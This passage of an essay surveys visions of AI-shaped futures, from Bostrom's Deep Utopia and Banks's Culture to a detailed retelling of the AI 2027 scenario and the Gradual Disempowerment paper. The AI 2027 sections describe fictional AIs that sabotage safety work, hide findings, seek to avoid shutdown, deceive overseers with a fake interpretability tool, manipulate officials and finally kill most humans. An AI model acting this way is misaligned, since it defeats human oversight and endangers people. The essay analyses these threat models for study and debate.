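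Even the egalitarian utopia might produce a superintelligence by accident. Tegmark takes this scenario from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, in which robots make everything free and people share experiences through a network of brain implants called Vertebrane. Some people, the "Vites", live almost entirely in virtual worlds while the network feeds and washes their bodies. Tegmark thinks they would naturally go on to upload their minds. Without biological brains to limit them, some might keep enlarging their minds until they started an intelligence explosion. He introduces the gatekeeper as a way to prevent this.

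Extinction is the one change that humans could not reverse, so even a small yearly risk of it matters over a long period. Tegmark's chapter covers the next 10,000 years. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humans would have a 37% chance of surviving the first thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving all ten thousand. For an even chance of lasting that long, they would need to keep the risk below about one in 14,000 a year. No human government has been anything like that stable. This is the best argument for a guardian that never tires or changes its mind, but a guardian with the wrong goals would pursue them just as persistently.

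## Bostrom's question of what people do when machines do everything better

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world where the machines have good goals and keep them, nobody is poor, ill or at war, and people can have more or less whatever they ask for. He asks what people would then do with themselves, and whether their lives would still have a point. He leaves aside how humanity might get there.

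Bostrom calls such a place a "solved world". It is "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Technology can also reshape human nature, along with everything else. He presents these ideas as a week of fictional lectures by an older version of himself, with handouts, interruptions and fables about woodland animals. He does not defend every answer he explores.

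### Two kinds of redundancy

Bostrom separates two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work. He considers this problem relatively superficial, and his remedy is a culture of leisure, in which schools and customs prepare people to enjoy hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) finds this remedy persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical examples of such cultures.

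Even shallow redundancy might never be complete. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists three reasons some paid work could survive. One is comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein also rely on. The others are that customers may prefer a human for some tasks, and that people may insist on human judgement in moral matters, such as sentencing a criminal.

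Deep redundancy extends to what people do outside work. If a woman who goes running three mornings a week loses her job, she has more time to run and the same reasons for doing it. In a solved world, she starts to lose those reasons too. She runs to stay healthy, but in one of Bostrom's examples tiny robots condition people's bodies while they sleep. She also runs to cheer herself up and hopes that getting up early will make her more disciplined, but engineers who can edit brains could improve her mood and discipline directly. She would then run only because she likes it, and she may like it less when she knows that it does nothing for her health.

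Studying would also become unnecessary if brain editing could install a language overnight. Raising a child is harder to hand over to a machine. If a machine could feed, teach and comfort a girl better than her father can, he would give her worse care by insisting on doing it himself. But she may want her father to read to her at bedtime, and a machine that reads better would not satisfy that wish. His effort still matters because of who he is to her, at least while nobody alters what she wants.

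### What would still be worth doing

According to The Independent, Bostrom proposes "five rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure. A solved world could offer safe wireheading, the direct stimulation of pleasure in the brain, so people with nothing else to do could at least live in bliss. Bostrom asks readers not to dismiss this too quickly, since they know only poor approximations such as drugs.

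The second is the quality of experience. People with enhanced minds could appreciate art and scientific truths that are now beyond anyone. Bostrom is unsure whether they would eventually run out of profound things to appreciate, but he points out that some pleasures do not wear out. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

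Appreciation is rather passive, so the third defence is activity for its own sake, such as walking the dog or playing snooker. The fourth is artificial purpose, a goal that people adopt to have something to strive for. Mountaineers already do this, since a helicopter could take them up a mountain but they would not count that as climbing it. Artificial goals can also matter a great deal to other people. Kirkus Reviews highlights Bostrom's remark that more people cheer a goal in football than the eradication of a disease.

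Bostrom's fifth defence, for people who want to be of real use, is purposes that come from ties to other people and to traditions. Someone may want a gift that a friend made by hand. A grandmother may have hoped that her descendants would remember her, and a machine cannot remember her for them. A robot also cannot fast on Yom Kippur in a person's place.

Bostrom also considers creating such ties deliberately. One person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber someone to rescue. Astral Codex Ten calls this gimmicky, and it seems circular, because the first person creates the problem only so that the second can solve it. The handmade gift is a better case, because the friend wants it whether or not the maker lacks a purpose.

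Whether any of this makes a life meaningful depends on what meaning requires. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, it requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that people in a solved world would fail this test. He replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than people have today, and he asks why that isn't enough. Under his own theory of meaning, it can be. Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not defend this theory against its rivals. He also says that Bostrom never explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure, which readers would need to know to judge whether the exchange is a good one.

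Calum Chace, another reviewer, doubts the premise because every solution in the past has revealed new problems, and he strongly suspects that this will continue. He prefers the writer Kevin Kelly's idea of "protopia", where life is very good and gets slightly better every day. He may be right about science and politics, but new problems would give people a purpose only if people solved them. If machines solved them better, people would be just as redundant in a protopia.

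### If people can change their own minds

Once people can alter their minds at will, pleasure and rich experience are the safest of the five defences, because people would get them by editing their brains. The same technology could produce a feeling of meaning on demand, so nobody would have to *feel* useless, though people would then worry about whether the feeling was true.

People can also still do things for their own sake. But enjoyment becomes a poorer guide to what is worth doing, because engineers could make someone love counting blades of grass as much as another person loves music.

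Editing one's own desires could either strengthen an artificial purpose or destroy it. A climber who can delete her wish to reach the summit when she gets her first blister never had much of a goal. She could have the wish fixed in place beforehand, and then she would really need to reach the top, but her earlier self would have imposed that need without having to endure the blisters.

Astral Codex Ten argues that complete knowledge would spoil sport too. If a computer could predict how much each weightlifter would be able to lift after two years of perfect training, the result would be known before the contest began. If everybody had an artificial body, whoever had the best one would win. Chess has survived machines that play far better than any human, but those machines don't predict which player will win. People could agree not to look at the forecast. Bostrom briefly mentions a more drastic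 solution, which is to have zones where the technology of utopia does not operate and a climber who falls into a crevasse may die. The review favors this suggestion most and raises the question of what should happen if the dying climber changes her mind and shouts for help.

Ties to other people last only if people don't edit their own desires. A man who longs for his brother's company could remove the longing instead, which would save them both effort. Obligations to the dead may last better, because the dead cannot change what they hoped for. Religion is more vulnerable. The review asks how people could confess and atone if they could remove their sinfulness with neurotechnology, or have faith if superhuman intelligence had settled whether there is a god.

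Status would stay scarce however rich the world became, according to *New Book Summary*, a newsletter's account of the book, because only one person can be the best at something. People would therefore have a lasting reason to compete, unless they edited out their desire to win.

One of Bostrom's stories is about who should decide on such changes. A rich man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater. The trustees do not know how to benefit a thing without preferences, so they connect the heater to an AI, and the heater gradually becomes superintelligent. A character then asks whether they should have let it stay a space heater if it had refused at the start. The question also applies to unenhanced humans. A guardian would have to either enhance them against their will or respect a refusal that may leave them unable to understand what they refused.

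### Living beside the Minds

Astral Codex Ten complains that none of Bostrom's several short stories is set in utopia, though its author is not sure he could write such a story himself. The novelist Iain M. Banks set a whole series in a utopia called the Culture, a galactic civilisation of about thirty trillion people in which vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the starships and most of the large habitats.

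In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks writes that the Culture's people live for three and a half to four centuries, can switch off pain, and have glands that release drugs on command. Machines too simple to be conscious do the routine work, so nobody exploits anybody, and human labour is much like a hobby. Starships don't need humans, whose status aboard is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Nothing is compulsory, although a drone follows each murderer for life to prevent a second murder. Anyone may call a referendum, in which each human and each machine has one vote. A machine usually carries out the result, but Banks says that power is widely distributed and that nobody has much of it.

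The Culture is therefore a friendly case of what Chalmers calls inferiority. It has solved nearly every problem except the human wish not to feel useless. One outlet for that wish is supervising machinery, a form of artificial purpose that the Culture provides as public policy by adjusting the amount of supervision to the number of people who want to do it. The other is Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations and sometimes interferes to improve them. Few citizens work for Contact, but the rest take satisfaction in its good works and feel, as Banks puts it, "vicariously useful".

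Banks suggests that the drug glands serve as a kind of alarm. If most people chose to spend their lives in a stupor, the Culture would know that something was wrong with reality and try to fix it. This alarm would be less reliable in Bostrom's solved world, where people could remove the discontent along with its symptoms.

*The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the Culture as liberalism on the largest possible scale, with dark places like every other utopia. Banks seems to have found it hard to set a story there. In *The Player of Games*, the hero has to leave the Culture for a cruel empire where the outcome of a game decides who rules.

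### Yudkowsky's extra lion

Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* argues that the trouble with the Culture is the Minds. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but he could have done it without them. Yudkowsky would enjoy the story more without Aslan. He asks readers to imagine the Culture's wealth, health and freedom without any Minds, and asks whether they wouldn't prefer to remain the main characters.

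He objects to placing superior minds alongside people who need to be needed, but not to such minds existing, and he thinks a large enough universe probably contains plenty of them already. Contact's good works do not solve this problem, because the Minds could do them faster and better. Rescuing people also can't give life a lasting purpose, since there may eventually be no one left to rescue.

Yudkowsky would rather have humans grow slowly into Minds, at a pace that keeps life interesting. He also wants the first superintelligence to have no consciousness if possible, so that humanity doesn't create a new kind of person, possibly one with a better claim to the future, before deciding whether it wants to. If human-level people must share a world with Minds, he thinks designers should give the people different emotions so that they don't feel overshadowed.

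One of his readers objected that humans need the Minds, because without them ambitious people would eventually wreck the Culture, as they have wrecked earlier societies. Another pointed out that among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately. Everyone else would then be overshadowed by that person unless they held them back, and it would be odd to hold someone back merely because others are not ready.

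Yudkowsky's plan to make the superintelligence unconscious takes away the rival character, but people would have something to do only if the machine also held back and told them to work things out for themselves. The runner's exercise is just as unnecessary whether or not the machine that looks after her body is conscious.

I think the best reply to Yudkowsky is that people live in many stories at once, and the Minds are main characters in only some of them. Most people today have no effect on the course of history, yet they do not feel that someone has stolen their lives. A woman in the Culture can still be the main character in her marriage, her friendships and her quarrel with her sister. A Mind could give the sister better advice than the woman can, but it could not take the woman's place in the quarrel.

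This reply covers private life fairly well, but not how people together decide what kind of civilisation to have. An ordinary citizen today has little influence over that decision, but humans as a whole have nearly all the influence. In the Culture, humans vote and the Minds handle the rest. People who care mainly about those close to them could live there happily, but losing self-government would be a real loss to those who value it.

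### Danaher's cyborgs and players

John Danaher, a legal scholar at the University of Galway, welcomes the end of paid work. Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always notice. He is more worried about the automation of the rest of life. He thinks it threatens people in five ways:

- it blocks human achievement;
- it makes the world harder to understand, which encourages superstition about technology;
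- it distracts people;
- it manipulates and dominates them;
- it turns them from agents who change things into "moral patients" who merely receive benefits.

The last threat resembles Yudkowsky's complaint. Danaher considers two ways to resist. In a cyborg utopia, people merge with machines to stay relevant in the real world, much as Kurzweil hopes. Danaher makes a detailed case for this but concludes that it has practical and ethical risks and is less attractive than it first appears. He prefers a virtual utopia, in which people stop competing with machines and spend their time inventing games and exploring virtual worlds. He denies that this amounts to giving up, arguing that much of what people call reality is already "virtual" in his sense and that much of what happens in virtual worlds is real.

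A game provides the playing field without superior minds that Yudkowsky asks for, since the rules can exclude them. Players can also achieve something, because winning requires skill even if nobody outside needs the result. But Danaher's virtual worlds depend on technology that machines may run, so his fourth threat applies there too. A world that someone else has designed to absorb its players is a good place to manipulate them. The Culture uses games this way, diverting its megalomaniacs into immensely complicated ones, some so absorbing that players can forget the real world exists. This is kinder than prison and keeps them too occupied to do harm. A whole population occupied like this would pose equally little threat to whoever ran the world outside.

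### Work, worth and self-respect

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is less worried in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes that a task does not become meaningless because an AI could do it better. He notes that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to trouble them. He gives the example of spending a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster. He also thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. He adds that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting had no point.

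These are good answers to the worry that someone else is better, but less complete answers to deep redundancy, where nobody needs the task done at all. Amodei says people could spend years on a difficult project, as they do now when they take up research or found a company. But a researcher today wants to find something out. If a machine could supply the answer in a second, the research would be more like a long crossword, which people may enjoy but few would describe as their life's work.

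Amodei found the economic question harder than the question of meaning. He expected comparative advantage to keep people employed for a while and something new to replace the present economy after that, perhaps including a universal basic income. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he listed human purpose among the risks of powerful AI. He still thought people could find it in stories and projects they love, but only if society broke the link between producing economic value and feeling worthwhile, and he acknowledged that society might handle this badly. He also described people being "puppeted" by AI systems that tell them what to do and say at every moment. They might live good lives by most measures but would have no freedom and no pride in anything they did.

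In the early 1930s, the social researchers Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had more free time than before, but they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs and politics. This counts against the idea that people naturally fill empty days with hobbies, though the villagers were also poor and anxious, which people in a solved world would not be.

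A later study comes closer to separating work from its social meaning. In 2014 the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though retirement gave them no more free time. Their explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to have a job, so the newly retired no longer felt they were failing. That supports Amodei and suggests that Moravec chose well when he called his payment a pension. But unlike someone born into a solved world, these retirees lived in a society that still needed other people's work, and most of them had probably worked themselves.

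### Bostrom since *Deep Utopia*

"AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", a paper marked as new on Bostrom's website in August 2026, suggests that the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host" may be the basis for norms that matter greatly to how people should develop AI. The host would be whatever minds have the most influence in the universe at large. If such a host exists, humanity would be a minor character in the larger story even without Minds of its own, as Yudkowsky already assumes.

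In the interview *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, Bostrom discussed another paper, which asks only what would be best for people alive now and leaves aside the generations who would never be born if AI killed everyone. He argues that developing AI would probably raise the life expectancy of people alive now even if it were quite risky, because without it they will all die anyway.

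A hypothetical example shows how much risk this reasoning could justify. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,000 years if it goes well, but would die at once if it goes badly. If she considers only the number of years, she should accept superintelligence when the chance of it going well is above 4%, since 4% of 1,000 is 40. This assumes that a year in a solved world is worth as much to her as a year now. If it were worth only a tenth as much, the chance would have to be above 40%.

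## The two endings of AI 2027

Bostrom takes the chance of a good outcome as given in his argument about life expectancy. In April 2025 five forecasters published *AI 2027*, which tries to show, month by month, how a good or bad outcome might come about (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* tells a single story up to October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against its makers. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and by 2030 machines have killed nearly everyone. In the other the committee slows down, and people live in plenty under machines that a small group controls.

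### How the authors built it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a shorter scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted $100 million training runs and US chip export controls. Eli Lifland leads the all-time rankings of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen did AI safety research, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it readable.

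The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. For the second ending, they went back to the vote where the two split and looked for the most likely route from there to a future in which humans stay in control, so the endings are not two equal forecasts.

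In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. A story with twenty independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of coming true as written.

### From faster research to superintelligence

OpenBrain, the leading American company in the story, trains its systems mainly to do AI research. AI 2027 measures the resulting speedup with a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of ordinary research on algorithms that the company completes in one week with AI's help.

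| Date in the story | System | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable but scatterbrained assistant | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with most human staff no longer useful | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

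In the race ending, superintelligence follows in December 2027. The multiplier on algorithmic progress rises more slowly than the amount of thinking, because experiments need computing power and OpenBrain has a limited supply. In September the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, yet algorithmic progress is only 50 times faster. Algorithms account for only about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5, times as fast.

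A high multiplier also means that research reaches any limit sooner. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, systems working 100 times faster would run out after 18 to 37 days. The story therefore assumes that the limits are far off, and whether they are is the question of diminishing returns. The final stretch takes about a year in the story, but AI 2027 says it could go five times faster or slower, lasting about ten weeks or five years.

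Agent-4's goals go wrong because of how OpenBrain trains it. Training rewards success at difficult tasks, but it can reward honesty only where somebody can check the answer, so elsewhere the system learns to appear honest. From Agent-3 on, the systems also reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people cannot read and that each carry perhaps a thousand times more information than a word. AI 2027 concedes that the story would be considerably more hopeful if the first automated researchers still reasoned in plain English.

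Agent-4's goals end up being roughly to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It gives human preferences about as much weight as most people give those of insects. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself rather than to the Spec, OpenBrain's written rules for its models.

### The vote

OpenBrain's researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when they add random noise to its workings, which could mean it has been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Monitoring of its internal activity also suggests that it thinks about deception and takeover at odd moments. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The safety team asks the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive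 and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two changed votes decide the future of humanity. This storytelling device shows that both endings start from the same evidence. *AI 2027* favors slowing down. One of its notes also calls it very plausible that nobody would catch such a system at all, in which case the committee would never face the choice.

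### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-5 starts as an adviser, and by December 2027 cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress talk to it for hours every day. The few who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. Agent-5 also begins to persuade officials through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and AI 2027 deliberately avoids assuming that a machine could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 trades favours, plays down arguments against its own interests and gives the committee evidence that it is safe, including a fake mind-reading tool that passes every test but always reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. This is among the more believable parts of the story, since the officials already want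 to trust Agent-5 and most of its advice is excellent.

By mid-2028 people still have to approve major decisions, but they almost always accept what Agent-5 recommends. It persuades American commanders, who take humans out of the loop, that China is building terrifying weapons. Chinese systems make the same argument in Beijing. The two sides' machines then end the arms race by proposing a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations but actually serves the machines that designed it. By late 2029 leaders and managers only go through the motions of their jobs, while almost everybody else lives on a luxurious basic income. Poverty has ended and most diseases have cures. Most people think the alignment problem has been solved.

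Consensus-1 waits because it values certainty more than speed. In the final chapter of this branch, it decides in mid-2030 that people are too much of an obstacle to its expansion. It kills nearly all of them within hours and stores scans of their brains for study or possible revival. Later it engineers human-like creatures that are to humans as corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like settings, watch reports of what the machines are doing and excitedly approve of everything.

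These creatures result from Agent-4's training, which rewarded it for impressing evaluators. That left it with a desire for approval, which animals bred to approve can satisfy without any people. This outcome is stranger than Wozniak's pampered pets, because the machine gets rid of humans but preserves the trait it liked in them.

The killing is the least well-supported part of the forecast. Keeping people alive would take very little of Consensus-1's resources, as Moravec and Kurzweil said of their machines, so even a slight concern for people might save them. AI 2027 assumes Consensus-1 has none, but a system trained on human writing might retain a little. The loss of control doesn't depend on this assumption. AI 2027 puts humanity's last plausible chance of controlling its future in December 2027, more than two years before the killing.

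### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that lets half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers then ask isolated copies the same questions, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. From these lies, the researchers learn that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries about how AI systems work, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

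Safer-1, which replaces Agent-4, reasons in English, so people can read its plans. Its goals are still wrong, and it makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Researchers try different training methods and read its reasoning to see which goals each method produces, until they arrive at Safer-2, which has the right goals. Each system then helps to check the next. By April 2028 Safer-4 is superintelligent, and AIs have written most of the argument that it is safe. The human researchers can't keep up and disagree about whether to believe the argument, so even in this ending people have to trust an AI they don't understand.

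The slowdown also erases OpenBrain's lead over China. To regain it, the President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

People's lives then improve enormously. Anyone who loses a job gets a basic income, new medicines arrive every week, and a superintelligent adviser on each person's phone answers honestly, "except on certain topics". Inequality rises sharply, but everyone has enough. Around 2030, AI systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese government without bloodshed, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

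For most people, 2028 is much the same in both endings. Both even contain the same sentence saying that the machines manage job losses so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. An ordinary citizen that autumn could not tell which ending they were in, because machines that planned to kill everyone later would have every reason to treat people well until then.

### Whom an obedient machine obeys

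By the end of 2027 the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Safer-4 obeys them, which gives them more power than any earlier government had.

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler with loyal machines would not need them. *AI 2027* describes two ways someone could acquire such machines. A few executives or security staff could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to them, and have those AIs build the same loyalty into the next generation. Or someone could use the authority of a formal position. If the Spec tells the AIs to obey the chief executive, the chief executive can order them to make their successors personally loyal, which probably wouldn't be illegal. The result might still look like a democracy, with AIs managing public opinion so well that nobody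 would need to fake an election.

The same techniques that align AIs to a person could align them to the law. In the story, the committee instructs the AIs not to help with unapproved changes to their successors' goals, and lets each member read the records of the other members' conversations with the AIs. Readable reasoning also makes hidden loyalties easier to detect. But the records only protect the members from one another, and don't protect the public if the members agree among themselves. When voters ask during the 2028 election campaign who controls the AIs, the Vice President only alludes to a group of experts.

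AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power. A divided committee might, because members who favour democracy could alert Congress or the press. But members might also hold on to power because they are ambitious or fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes. Safer-4's successors could also show them a safe, bloodless and superficially democratic way to keep it. The authors think the members would probably have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, before outsiders knew about it.

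Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario also gives power only to whoever controls the machine. "AI 2027" adds an account of how this could happen without a plan, through a series of emergency decisions that each seem reasonable. Humanity stays in charge as a species, but most people live as dependants, much as they do in the last years of the race ending. Here their providers are human and may feel some sympathy for them, but human rulers can also be vindictive, unlike an indifferent machine.

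The authors do not recommend this ending. They reject many of the choices in it, say it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and describe it as their best guess at how people could "muddle through" with luck and with "virtuous people winning power struggles". They also think several companies, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it.

### Disputes over the dates

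The dates depend heavily on the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, which the research organisation METR measures by the time a skilled human would need. AI 2027 says this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Its forecast gave substantial weight to the possibility that the doublings would keep speeding up, each taking 10% less time than the one before.

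In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of this model. The main problem is easy to see. If the first doubling takes *D* months, all the later ones together add up to

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*D*,

so with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the task length becomes infinite in under four years. It does so whether today's systems can manage tasks of an hour or of a second, which means that the curve would predict superhuman programmers soon almost regardless of how capable AI is now. Titotal also objected that a graph on the scenario's website did not come from the model.

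The authors had a partial defence. If a system that can do everything humans can do ever arrives, it will have no limit on task length, so the growth must speed up at some point. But that doesn't show that the speed-up has started, or that 10% is the right figure. The authors accepted some of the criticism. In July 2025 they moved their median date for a superhuman programmer back by a year and a half, and in December they replaced the graph, acknowledging a mistake in how they made it.

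Some readers also took the title too literally. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were later, with Lifland's for the arrival of a superhuman programmer at 2030. After they released a new model in December 2025, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for "possible destruction of humanity". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* by showing that their estimates had changed gradually.

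In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. Alexander was more enthusiastic that July. His *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) credits the scenario with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. He is one of its authors, though, and accurate early chapters are weak evidence for the later ones. The authors wrote that their forecast up to 2026 mostly extended existing trends and was much better grounded than the rest.

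### Disputes over the politics

Other critics doubted the scenario's account of how companies and governments would behave. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Larsen once worked, praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path in it and says the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". The scenario's authors largely concede the point about alignment. The criticism may also apply to the politics, since the committee in the slowdown ending gives up a lead during an arms race and then allows a mostly fair election.

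The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay from the same month as the scenario, that institutions take decades to adopt a powerful technology. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the American military and civil service hand over much of their work to AI in about a year, because fear of China overcomes their caution. Members of the two groups later wrote a joint article about where they agree, which the AI Futures Project lists among its November 2025 posts.

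The AI Futures Project later revised one of AI 2027's political assumptions. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. OpenBrain would therefore lose its lead almost at once if it paused, but no single committee would start out controlling all the best machines.

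### A plan instead of a forecast

In both endings human diplomats fail to agree on a slowdown, and machines design the eventual treaty. AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, begins with humans making the deal. Published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention it would have arrived in 2030, three years later than in *AI 2027*.

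In their introduction to Plan A for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox write that *AI 2027* ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. That is slightly harsher than the original, which leaves open whether the committee gives up its power. Plan A addresses both dangers. The two governments ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, which gives researchers about a decade to work on alignment. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also spreads development across several companies and countries and requires AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained system). Outsiders could then look for the secret loyalties that *AI 2027* warned about. Most people would still not own or direct these systems, so they would depend on their governments to use that openness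 on their behalf.

The plan also depends on computing power remaining essential. *AI 2027* estimates that a hidden data centre with 5% of the previous computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, so a little cheating would not matter much at first. A discovery that allowed superintelligence to be built with little computing power would undermine that reasoning.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of. He told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. He had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan by the time he discussed it on a Lawfare podcast.

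## Losing influence gradually, without a machine takeover

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, leaders follow a machine's advice until they no longer decide anything, as the machine had planned. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025) that people could end up just as powerless without any machine planning it. They use "disempowerment" to mean that humanity loses the ability to influence what happens to it. In their account, this can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks, because companies, governments and audiences keep choosing machines over people, one task at a time and often for sensible reasons.

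The comfortable futures that Moravec and Hanson describe depend on institutions continuing to protect people who no longer work, through the vote for Moravec's pensioners and the courts for Hanson's investors. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that institutions protect people partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have never been able to run without people.

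### Why institutions have needed people

Companies need workers who are fed and at least somewhat willing, and governments need taxpayers and obedient soldiers. These needs restrain even selfish owners and rulers. People easily overlook this restraint because every society has had it.

Replacing people removes this restraint and also weakens deliberate forms of control. Strikes withhold labour and boycotts withhold money, so neither achieves much against an institution that needs little labour or money from the people taking part.

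Companies now make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. As machines take over the work, wages shrink as a share of income, and companies sell more to other companies and to governments. Suppose a landowner can grow wheat or rent the fields to a data centre for solar panels. The landowner will choose whichever pays more, and people with a small share of the world's income may not be able to outbid the data centre.

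Culture, meaning the ideas and customs that people pass on, has also depended on people, because a belief that led its followers to stop farming or raising children tended to disappear with them. Once machines do the farming, a society could adopt beliefs that are ruinous for human life without becoming poorer or weaker. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an Alignment Forum post that rejects much of the paper, accepts this point. Machines would also produce most of what people read and watch, and might be many people's closest companions. Whatever held people's attention would spread, whether or not it was good for them.

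States depend on people for money, administration and force. They could instead tax automated companies, use AI officials and deploy robot police.

A loss in one of these areas can speed up losses in the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that let them replace more. A government that depends on those companies' taxes has little reason to refuse. People who spend their days with likeable machines may come to think it fair or normal to let machines decide.

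*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. In support, it claims that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the evidence for that is mixed. In 2023 a team led by the political scientist Andrew Guess reported that switching Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election did not significantly change how polarised they were.

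Feedback can also work in people's favour. For example, well-paid citizens can fund a free press, which exposes officials who neglect them. In the discussion below the Alignment Forum post, its author wondered why the economy, culture and the state, which start in fairly good order, would not keep one another that way. The spiral can begin only if something counteracts this feedback, and in the paper that is the falling cost of doing without people.

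### A state that lives on machines

The effect on government is easiest to see in its budget. A hypothetical state now collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from people's wages and spending. After automation, it is three times as rich but collects only 15 units from people.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people | 80 | 15 |
| Revenue from automated companies | 20 | 285 |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of people stop working and spending | 8% | 0.5% |
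| Revenue lost if a third of the automated companies move abroad | 7% | 32% |

The government can now ignore a general strike more easily than a letter from a large company. Schools and hospitals used to pay for themselves in part, since educated and healthy workers paid more tax. Now they are only expenses, and schools can lose funding to power stations that increase revenue, year after year, even if no official wishes children harm.

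Citizens can still vote, but they also have time to protest and only their numbers to bargain with. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, thinks governments might respond by restricting civil liberties. Robot police, like the loyal machines in *AI 2027*, would not refuse to enforce the restrictions. A democracy that spends heavily on its unemployed citizens could fall behind a state that silences them.

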